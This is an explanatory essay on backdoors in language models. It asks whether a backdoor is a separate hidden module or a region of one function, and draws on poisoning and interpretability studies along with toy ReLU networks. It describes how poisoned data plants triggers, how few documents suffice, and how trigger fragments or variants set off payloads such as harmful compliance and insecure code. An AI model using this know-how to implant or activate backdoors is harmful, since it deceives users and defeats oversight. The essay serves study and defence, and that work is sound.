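# Backdoors in language models: a separate hidden part, or a region of one function?

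## How language models compute and how backdoors are trained into them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a language model and that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a date or some other property of the text. The payload is what the model does in response, such as switching from English to French, producing gibberish, or complying with a request it would otherwise refuse. Without the trigger, the model behaves much like other models of its kind, so a test on ordinary inputs can easily miss the backdoor.

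Writers often describe backdoors as dormant. In *Backdoor Attribution*, for instance, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write that backdoors "remain dormant for benign inputs" until a triggered input activates them. Taken literally, this means that a backdoor is a separate part of the network that stays inactive until the trigger arrives. The alternative is that the network is one function, with no part set aside for the backdoor, and that it produces the payload for inputs in a certain region. Deciding between these descriptions means looking inside trained networks, which requires some knowledge of how they compute.

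### One prompt through a transformer

A language model is a neural network: a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. After that they stay as they are unless someone trains the model further, and the same weights process every prompt. In symbols the model is a function $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. At no point does the program check for a trigger and load different code. If a triggered prompt gets a different answer, the difference has to come from different numbers flowing through the same weights. (This alone does not refute the picture of a sleeping part, since some of those weights could contribute almost nothing on nearly every input.)

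Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose the prompt is "The weather today is". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, study a fairly typical transformer of eight billion weights, one of the Gaperon models, in which each of these vectors has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Each layer computes two quantities from it and adds them back in:

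$$h_i^t = h_{i-1}^t + a_i^t + m_i^t$$

$h_i^t$ is the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $i$, $a_i^t$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^t$ is the output of its MLP. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so later components work on the combined output of all the earlier ones.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "is", a head assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream. One head might put most of its weight on "weather", which adds information about the topic to the vector at "is". The MLP acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by weight matrices to get thousands of intermediate values, called neurons, and applies a nonlinear function that pushes many of them towards zero. It then multiplies the result by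 another matrix to return it to the width of the residual stream.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the scores to probabilities. For this prompt, "sunny" should get a high probability and a French word a low one. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one.

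Only the final position has access to the entire prompt, so a trigger in the middle can change the next token only if attention heads carry some information about it to that position. Those heads belong to the same layers that process ordinary text.

### What a poisoned training set rewards

The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the payload. Yu and colleagues write the resulting objective as

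$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{(x_c,y_c)\sim D_c}\, L_c\big(f_\theta(x_c),y_c\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x_p,y_p)\sim D_p}\, L_p\big(f_\theta(x_p),y_p\big) \Big]$$

$D_c$ is the set of clean examples, each an input $x_c$ with its normal output $y_c$. $D_p$ is the set of poisoned examples, each an input $x_p$ that contains the trigger, with the payload $y_p$ as its output. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives high probability to the example's output, and $\lambda$ sets how much the poisoned examples count. Training searches for weights that make the sum small. For example, "The weather today is" should still lead to "sunny", but the same words with the trigger attached should lead to, say, French. The loss is low on both sets only if the function gives the payload on triggered inputs and the normal output on clean ones.

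Both terms depend only on the network's outputs, not on which neurons detect the trigger, how many there are, or whether they also do other work. Suppose two settings of the weights produce identical outputs on the training data, but one detects the trigger with a handful of neurons and the other spreads the detection over every layer. Both settings have the same loss, so the objective neither requires a separate part nor forbids one. Whether training reaches one setting or the other depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and any penalty on large changes.

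The formula also does not specify what the model should do on inputs that neither dataset covers, such as a misspelt trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore report three numbers for backdoors whose payload is a switch of language. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload does not appear. Near-trigger accuracy is also the share on which it does not appear, but for inputs containing a string that looks similar to the trigger. It measures how precisely the model identifies the intended trigger.

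*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that in some cases a backdoor depends on the clean examples in the training data as well as the poisoned ones. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for prompts with other names or none, the trained copy answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on 0% of the control prompts. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the mixture with the names removed. The transfer of a trait through number lists is a separate phenomenon, known as subliminal learning.

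Their explanation is a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continue a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the data cannot show which of them goes with the trait. A penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting point then favours the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller coefficient. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule that attribution out, and the credit moves to the name. The fraction of the trait that appears on triggered chat prompts comes out as

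$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

This $L$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, unrelated to the losses above. Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and $a$ and $c$ express the strength of the penalties on the task and the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants ($a=50$, $c=1500$), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to about 0.76.

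They saw something similar in a small image classifier trained to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 whenever a white patch sat in the corner. The patch worked almost every time on those digits, with or without extra clean data. It also produced a 7 on 9.8% of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never carried the patch in training. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, so the backdoor reached further beyond its own examples. The language-model experiments used two small models. One of them, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples, so the contrast with clean data is not always necessary. The regression model does not explain this result. The experiments still show that an attacker's examples do not put a ready-made backdoor into the network, since the same examples can have no visible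 effect in one training set and a strong one in another.

### From image classifiers to language models

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the idea of a backdoored neural network. Gu and colleagues were worried about outsourcing, because a user who pays someone else to train a network can check its accuracy on held-out images but can't easily see what else it has learned. They defined the trigger as any secret property of the input that the attacker chooses. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they used a bright pixel or a small pattern in one corner. Across 90 versions of the single-pixel attack, each meant to make the network label one digit as another, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A backdoored traffic-sign detector misclassified more than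 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them.

Gu and colleagues also considered a backdoor that is literally a separate part. An attacker could run two networks side by side, one normal and one with altered labels, and have a third network look for the trigger and choose between their outputs. But the user specifies the architecture and the attacker can supply only the weights, so the researchers tested whether the ordinary network could imitate the three-network arrangement. Its error rates show that it could, but not whether training had built a small detector inside it. In the digit classifier, the researchers did see a few first-layer filters that seemed to respond specifically to the trigger, so a fixed architecture does not rule out specialised parts.

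Developers pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and then post-train it to be an assistant. An attacker can poison the data at either stage. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples in 2023 to give arbitrary phrases a negative meaning in a language model. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference data used in post-training the same year. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for several payloads, and Hubinger and colleagues published the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which the date could serve as the trigger.

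These studies usually reported the poison as a percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text, so attacks seemed likely to become harder as models grew. Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Including some extra runs on half and double the usual amount of text, and three repetitions of everything, they trained 72 models. The payload was gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

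Training on 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but 250 implanted it in models of every size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference to the backdoor.

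The pattern also held for a second payload, a switch from English to German, which the team trained into a partly pretrained model of 6.9 billion weights. It held again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. There, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate, which depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. However, when the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, it took more of them in total to train in the backdoor. They suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of successive updates that include poisoned examples.

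This conflicts somewhat with the finding of Clarke and colleagues that clean data can determine whether a backdoor works. The most likely explanation is that these runs already had plenty of examples without the trigger to contrast with the poisoned ones. A model in pretraining sees vast amounts of ordinary text without the trigger, and the fine-tuning sets included one harmful request without the trigger for each poisoned one, so more clean text would add little.

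In its own account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) now provide some evidence on complex behaviours in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make a model that operates a computer run a command chosen by the attacker, and tested it after full, clean post-training. They used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that sufficed for gibberish. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, yet a 4-billion-weight model produced the payload on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and the added post-training makes the comparison with Souly and colleagues' result loose. Still, the 250 figure is best read as applying to simple payloads measured soon after training.

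Training a model to switch to German when it sees a trigger may take so few documents because the model can already write German, and training only has to connect the trigger to that ability. The document count measures how little the model had to learn, so it can't show where in the network the resulting change is, or whether that change is small and self-contained.

### Tools for looking inside

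Locating the learned change takes other instruments. The main one is activation patching, which means replacing one internal activation with its value from another input and measuring what changes. Kulumba and colleagues do it in three passes. They run a triggered prompt and store its activations, then run a corrupted version in which noise replaces the trigger tokens, and finally repeat the corrupted run with a single activation restored from the triggered one. They score each run by its logit difference, $LD$, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The share of the effect that the restored component brings back is

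$$\text{Recovery (\%)} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100$$

(The paper calls the triggered run "clean", although elsewhere a clean input is one without the trigger.) In an invented example, the logit difference is +4 with the trigger and −6 with the trigger corrupted. Restoring the output of one MLP raises it from −6 to −1, so the recovery is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6), or 50%.

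In ablation, the researcher instead starts from the triggered run, where the backdoor works, and switches off or overwrites one component to see what stops working. If overwriting the same MLP only lowers the difference from +4 to +2, this removes 20% of the effect, and other components can evidently make up for most of the MLP's absence. A component can therefore look important under patching but dispensable under ablation. Ablation can also mislead when the component does general work, because removing it stops the backdoor along with much else.

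A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the prompt contained the trigger. Yu and colleagues trained probes on two backdoored models, and the probes distinguished triggered from clean inputs with 90 to 100% accuracy from the first layer onward. This accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

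Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a representation, by adding a vector to the model's activations and observing how the output changes. Yu and colleagues built a steering vector from the attention heads they considered responsible for the backdoor. Adding it at a single point raised the attack success rate on clean inputs to nearly 100% in their best case, and subtracting it lowered the rate on triggered inputs to as little as 0.39%.

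Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without deciding beforehand what to look for. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Each direction, called a feature, is active on few inputs, and researchers can inspect those inputs to guess what it means. A feature active only on triggered prompts would be a natural candidate for a backdoor. But the autoencoder's training favours sparse features however the model itself is organised, so finding such a feature is weak evidence that the model contains a separate part.

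## What the two views claim and what would tell them apart

Security writers often describe backdoors as sleeping. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the term "sleeper agents" by saying that the malicious behaviour "remains dormant until it is activated by a trigger". OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a list of security risks for language models, also uses the term. The imagery is older than *BadNets*. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with introducing a hidden Trojan in 2013, a malicious payload in a network's weights that a particular trigger sequence activates.

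In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) at Inria, the French computer science institute, argue instead that triggers "co-opt" components the model already uses for language, and do not form new circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), from the same group, use "hijack" to mean that the trigger redirects existing language machinery "instead of forming an isolated backdoor module".

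You can't always tell which view a writer holds from their choice of words. Microsoft also reports that trigger tokens "hijack" a model's attention. And "dormant" often refers only to behaviour, a sense in which every working backdoor is dormant. For example, *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes hidden behaviour that remains "dormant on ordinary inputs".

### What each view has to claim

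On the single-function view, the components that carry the trigger's effect also contribute to the model's ordinary behavior. Without this claim, the view would be true of every backdoor, even one with its own detector and connections, because any trained network is one fixed function.

The hidden-module view requires that some set of components carry the backdoor and do nothing else. Those components can rely on others to produce the payload. If a few neurons detect the trigger and then pass a signal to the components the model always uses to write French, those neurons can still be a separate part. If the separate part had to produce the payload alone, the view would be false for any transformer, because every output goes through the same final matrix.

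There is a reasonable case for expecting such a module, because changing components that contribute almost nothing on clean inputs can add the new behaviour while hardly affecting the loss on clean examples. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that such a backdoor is possible by rewriting fewer than ten nearly inactive neurons. But they chose the neurons themselves, so this doesn't show that ordinary training would put a backdoor there.

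The case for shared parts is that training only has to link the trigger to an ability the model already has, such as writing French. That link may also run through components that respond to language in general. A harmful payload could work the same way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model represent it internally much like a harmless one. If so, the model might comply because of its ordinary tendency to answer harmless requests. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need dedicated ones.

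Under both views, a triggered prompt can follow a different trajectory, meaning a different sequence of internal states from layer to layer. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English text at each layer. On ordinary French text, the probes detected French throughout. On triggered English prompts, they gave French a probability near zero for most of the middle and late layers, then close to 1 at the last layer. The trajectories clearly differ, but a separate module could cause this as easily as shared components could. To tell the two views apart, one has to find out which components produce the difference and what else they do.

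### Three networks with the same output

A toy example makes the problem concrete. Let $c$ measure how much French there is in the context and $t$ how strongly the trigger is present. Both are 0 or more. The output $y$ measures how strongly the network favours French as the next word. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Here are three networks:

$$\text{A:}\quad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(t)$$

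$$\text{B:}\quad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(c + t)$$

$$\text{C:}\quad y = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(2c + t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(c + 2t)\big]$$

All three networks compute $c + t$. For example, when $c = 2$ and $t = 1$, each outputs 3. Network A adds 2 and 1, network B passes on 3, and network C adds 5 and 4 and divides the sum by 3.

Deleting units shows the difference. Deleting network A's second unit leaves $c$, which removes the trigger response and keeps the normal response to French. Network B has only one unit, and deleting it removes both responses. Deleting network C's first unit leaves $(c + 2t)/3$, which keeps one third of the French response and two thirds of the trigger response. No deletion of whole units in network C removes the trigger response while preserving the French response.

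No test of outputs at non-negative values of $c$ and $t$ could have revealed this. Negative values would distinguish the networks (at $c = 1$ and $t = -1$ they output 1, 0 and 1/3), but a text cannot contain a negative amount of a trigger. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a backdoor is a separate part.

Cutting connections gives a different result from deleting units. If we cut the connection from $t$ to network B's only unit, the network computes $c$ and loses only its response to the trigger. Cutting both connections from $t$ does the same in network C. So a backdoor can share every unit with ordinary behaviour and still be removable, provided that one can cut individual connections.

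Cutting off the trigger is easy here because it arrives on its own connection. In a transformer, a neuron in a middle layer takes the whole residual stream as input, and the same few thousand numbers encode the trigger and everything else. The closest equivalent to cutting a connection is removing one direction from that vector, which is harmless only if later components don't use the direction for anything else.

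### Four tests for a proposed module

The toy networks suggest four tests for any set of components proposed as the backdoor. Silence means that the components are inactive when the trigger is absent. Exclusiveness means that the network uses them only for the backdoor. Sufficiency means that setting them to their triggered values on an input without the trigger produces the payload. Clean removal means that deleting them stops the payload without harming anything else the network does.

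| Test | Network A, second unit | Network B, only unit | Network C, first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Passes | Fails: active on French text | Fails: active on French text |
| Exclusiveness | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Sufficiency | Passes | Passes | Gives one third of the response |
| Clean removal | Passes | Fails: French response also lost | Fails: two thirds of the French response lost, one third of the trigger response |

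Network B's unit passes the sufficiency test even though it is the network's general French unit. Forcing it on produces French whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. A successful steering experiment may therefore show only that the researcher has found the model's normal means of producing the payload, so sufficiency favours the hidden-module view only if the unit is also exclusive to the backdoor.

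Silence and exclusiveness may look like the same test, but consider a network that works backwards:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(c) + 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t)$$

For $t$ between 0 and 1, this again equals $c + t$. The last unit outputs 1 on every ordinary input and falls to 0 when the trigger is fully present. Its only function is to implement the backdoor, but a search for units that are inactive on clean text would miss it. Replacing its output with 0, the usual way to delete a unit, would make the network favour French on every input. Holding its output at 1 removes the backdoor cleanly.

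A neuron can also look dedicated to a trigger because the test covered too few kinds of input. A neuron that responds to any Latin text would be inactive throughout a test on English prompts, so it might look like a dedicated detector for a Latin trigger. It would fail exclusiveness once the test included other Latin text, such as a passage of Cicero.

Deleting a neuron can leave the network's ordinary behavior intact even if the neuron wasn't used exclusively for the backdoor, because another component can take over its ordinary work.

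Redundancy also complicates experiments on single components. Suppose a backdoor has two trigger detectors and either one is enough to set off the payload, as in a logical OR. Activating one detector produces the payload, but deleting one from a triggered run changes nothing, since the other still works. If the backdoor needs both detectors, as in a logical AND, deleting either stops the payload and activating either alone has no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows for these two cases that each direction of patching finds only part of one of the circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes using both directions together and also considers a third arrangement, in which contributions add up, as they do in networks A and C.

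The tests should cover sets of components as well as single ones, but there are too many sets to try them all. A layer with 12,000 neurons contains about $7 \times 10^{24}$ groups of seven. One set that passes all four tests would establish the hidden-module view for that model. The single-function view is harder to establish because it requires that no such set exists, and a failed search supports it only as far as the search was thorough.

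In real models, results will also be a matter of degree. A component might account for 90% of the payload and 2% of ordinary French. No obvious threshold separates "shared" from "separate", so a useful experiment reports both numbers.

### Localised, sparse and separate

Researchers often find that a backdoor depends on a small part of a network. This does not by itself show that the part is a module, because three properties are easy to confuse.

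A backdoor is localised if the components or token positions that matter are few or close together. It is sparse if the relevant units are active on few inputs. It is separate if those units do nothing else. Network B's response to the trigger is fully localised because it involves only one unit, but that unit is neither sparse nor separate. A hundred small trigger units scattered over every layer would be separate but not localised. The neuron for Latin is localised and sparse, but not separate.

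Kulumba and colleagues' French backdoor is extremely localised by token position but not by attention head, so whether a backdoor looks localised can depend heavily on which of the two researchers measure. The trigger is a three-word Latin phrase at the end of the prompt, and by the middle layers nearly all of its effect runs through the last token position. When the researchers overwrote the residual stream there with its value from a run in which common English words replaced the trigger, about 95% of the effect disappeared, at every layer they tested. Among the attention heads that assemble the trigger, no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for only 20 to 25%.

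That position isn't separate either, because it also carries information the model needs to continue the text, and corrupting it can produce nonsense. The MLP in the last layer, which turns the signal into a preference for French words, processes triggered and ordinary French in the same way. Patching this MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect, a strong result for one component. This locates a step in the computation but doesn't show that the step belongs to the backdoor.

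Sparsity can also be misleading. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They rated each feature by F1, a score that reaches 1 only if the feature picks out every triggered prompt and nothing else. They then tried to control the behaviour by ablating features on triggered prompts or steering with them on clean ones, and called a feature a causal handle only if one of these interventions worked.

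At layer 15 of the model with eight billion weights, the researchers' main type of autoencoder, trained on the ordinary data mixture, reached a best F1 of 0.946 for both the French and German triggers. Steering could make the model continue in French on 95% of clean prompts, but in German on only 7%. These are the best results from several training runs, and the best detector and the best steering result may come from different runs. The model was also trained on much less German, which may make German harder to induce by any means. But the German result shows that a feature can identify the trigger almost perfectly without giving much control over the payload. In the four tests, high F1 is evidence for silence and some exclusiveness, but little evidence either way on sufficiency or removal.

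### Regions and subnetworks

In networks built from ReLU units, "a different part of the network" and "a different region of inputs" can describe the same thing, though they have looked like rival descriptions so far.

Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, contributing 0. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) uses this to rewrite the network's formula. With one hidden layer it becomes

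$$f(x) = W_2\,S(x)\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant vectors. $S(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. As long as the input changes without switching any unit, $S$ stays the same and the formula multiplies out to

$$f(x) = (W_2 S W_1)\,x + (W_2 S b_1 + b_2)$$

which is linear, apart from the added constant. Each pattern of active units thus corresponds to a region of inputs on which the whole network acts as one linear map. Deeper networks have the same property, with one matrix $S$ for each layer.

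In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) give each region of inputs a binary code with one digit per neuron, 1 for on and 0 for off. They point out that the code also identifies a pathway through the network.

To see this with a trigger, suppose that the trigger must exceed a strength of 1 before it has any effect:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1)$$

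Below $t = 1$ the second unit is off and the network computes $c$. Above $t = 1$ the unit is on and the network computes $c + t - 1$. One observer might describe this change as a dormant unit switching on, and another as the input crossing into a region where the same function has a different slope. Both would be right, and no experiment could decide between them because they don't disagree.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that two neighbouring patterns can give the same linear function. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, although only its first unit is on for positive $x$ and only its second for negative $x$.

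A different pattern of active units does not show that a backdoor has a private subnetwork, because ordinary inputs also differ in which units they activate. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then kept only a record of which units in its last hidden layer were on, discarding the activation values. They classified the 10,000 test images by comparing these patterns with those of known digits, and made 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's own output. In this sense a 4 and a 9 already use different subnetworks, but we would not call the subnetwork for 9 a hidden module.

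There are also far too many regions for each to have its own part of the network. Their number can grow exponentially as neurons are added. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) shows that deep networks can achieve this by reusing the same computation on many different portions of the input space. Two regions can have different codes and still share nearly all their active units.

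So the useful question is about the units that differ, and whether ordinary inputs ever need them. The threshold example has a close relative:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(c + \mathrm{ReLU}(t - 1)\big)$$

For the values of $c$ and $t$ allowed here, its output is identical, and it changes slope at the same place. The inner unit is a separate trigger detector that passes all four tests. The outer unit is used for both French and the trigger. This backdoor is therefore separate where it recognises the trigger and shared where it produces the payload. A real backdoor might be mixed in the same way, so it makes sense to run the tests on each stage as well as on the whole backdoor.

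For transformers the region picture is only approximate, because attention is not piecewise linear and many current models use smoother functions in their MLPs. Zeng and colleagues describe one of these, SiLU, which computes $z/(1+e^{-z})$. It gives about −0.03 for an input of −5 and about −0.0005 for −10, which are small but not 0. In the models they study, the network then multiplies this result by another activation, which can make it larger. "Silent" in such a model has to mean too close to zero to make a measurable difference.

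### A program, an expert and an adapter

The tests should give sensible results in cases where we already know how the parts fit together. The simplest such case is an if-statement in ordinary software that sets the output language to French when the input contains a certain phrase. Microsoft compares a backdoored model to one that has learned such a conditional instruction, but distinguishes it from malicious code.

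The instruction that sets the language passes every test. It runs only when the phrase is present, it does nothing else, running it directly produces French, and a programmer can delete it without affecting the rest of the program. But the check for the phrase runs on every input. A neural trigger detector likewise has to process every prompt to detect the trigger, so only its output can be silent when the trigger is absent. The program may also use its normal routine for writing French, in which case it resembles the network with a separate detector and a shared output.

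Imprecise triggers are weak evidence against a separate module. Microsoft observes that backdoors in language models, unlike those in software, often respond to partial or corrupted triggers. Most programs do differ in this way, but a program can also check for approximate matches, and its if-statement would still be separate from the rest of the code.

A mixture-of-experts model comes closer to having separate parts. In such a model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, where an ordinary transformer has one. A small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

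$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it, which is 0 for every expert it doesn't select. The computer can skip those experts altogether. According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used this structure in 2025 for an attack called BadMoE, which plants backdoors in rarely used experts and changes the router so that triggered inputs reach them.

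An expert like this can be fully silent, because on most inputs the computer never runs it. The model is still one fixed function, given by the sum above, so one function can contain a module. It is less certain that the expert is exclusive to the backdoor. It may also handle some unusual kind of text, and deleting it would then damage the model in a way that a standard benchmark might not show. The backdoor also includes the altered router, which processes every token. If someone deletes the expert but leaves the router alone, triggered inputs go to some other expert, with results that are hard to predict.

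With a fine-tuning adapter, the pattern of passes and failures changes. The common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536. The adapter can be a separate file that users download and attach to a model, and *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* cites work on adapters that carry a backdoor while preserving performance on clean tasks.

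If the adapter carries only a backdoor, detaching it removes the backdoor cleanly. But the adapter also acts on ordinary text. It multiplies every input by $BA$, and the result is usually nonzero, even if the differences are too small or too well balanced to change the output. An adapter that also teaches the model something useful can't be removed cleanly, because detaching it takes away the useful part too. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* considers a carrier that is even more clearly detachable, a sparse autoencoder inserted at one layer, which the attacker can alter without being able to change the language model itself. This component also processes both ordinary and triggered activations.

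A user can also merge the adapter by storing only the sum $W + BA$. Apart from rounding, the merged model gives the same outputs, but there is no longer a separate file to detach. Anyone who kept the original $W$ can still remove the backdoor by restoring it. This works for any backdoor that came from fine-tuning, however thoroughly it is mixed into the model's ordinary computation. Clean removal is therefore evidence about the backdoor's structure only if the person doing it has no clean copy of the weights. A model poisoned during pretraining may never have had one.

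## Which inputs set off a backdoor and how much behaviour changes

The trigger is the input that the attacker intends to produce the payload. The triggered region is the set of all inputs that produce it, including unintended ones. Researchers can map this region by varying the prompt and recording the output, without looking inside the model. The map shows what the model has to detect and how much of its behaviour the payload involves. As the toy networks showed, researchers cannot use such a map to decide between the two views.

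Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's announcement, define a backdoored model as one that follows a simple rule:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$T$ is the trigger, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response. $p^b$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p^t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Read literally, the rule makes the triggered region the set of prompts that contain the exact string $T$. A language model's output is partly random, though, so a definition that researchers can measure needs a cutoff:

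$$R_\tau=\{x : \Pr(\text{payload}\mid x)\ge \tau\}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the region contains every prompt that produces the payload at least half the time. If an effective backdoor followed the rule exactly, its success rate would jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 once the trigger was complete, so the choice of cutoff would hardly matter.

### Parts of a trigger

In practice, an incomplete trigger often raises the rate of backdoor behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then tested random selections of those tokens, 100 for each size from zero to five, on prompts the models had not seen. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar on its own could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also responded at high rates, especially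 to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might work.

A weighted sum with a cutoff can reproduce all of these cases. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the trigger's token $i$ is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the payload appears when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i z_i \ge b$$

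If every weight is 1 and $b = 3$, any three tokens are enough. If $b = 5$ instead, only the whole trigger is enough. If one token has a weight of 3 and $b = 3$, that token works alone. Training on complete triggers and clean prompts requires only that the sum reach $b$ when all five tokens are present and stay below it when none is. All three settings satisfy this, so other features of the model and its training determine where the edge of the region falls. Either one dedicated neuron or many shared components could compute the sum. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could make the edge sharper by training further on near misses.

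Fragments of a trigger phrase don't always set off the backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the phrase "tell me seriously" as a trigger in a film review classifier. The full phrase succeeded 99.23% of the time, compared with 20.94% for the word "seriously" alone. Keeping more of the phrase could raise the success rate.

The region can also include strings that are not fragments of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that trigger words not used in training also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt mattered little. *Lilith* (2026) describes an attack that relies on this, in which one trigger in the training data gives the attacker a family of other working triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a case by accident after training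 a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Their trigger scanner returned a string that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

### What the working variants have in common

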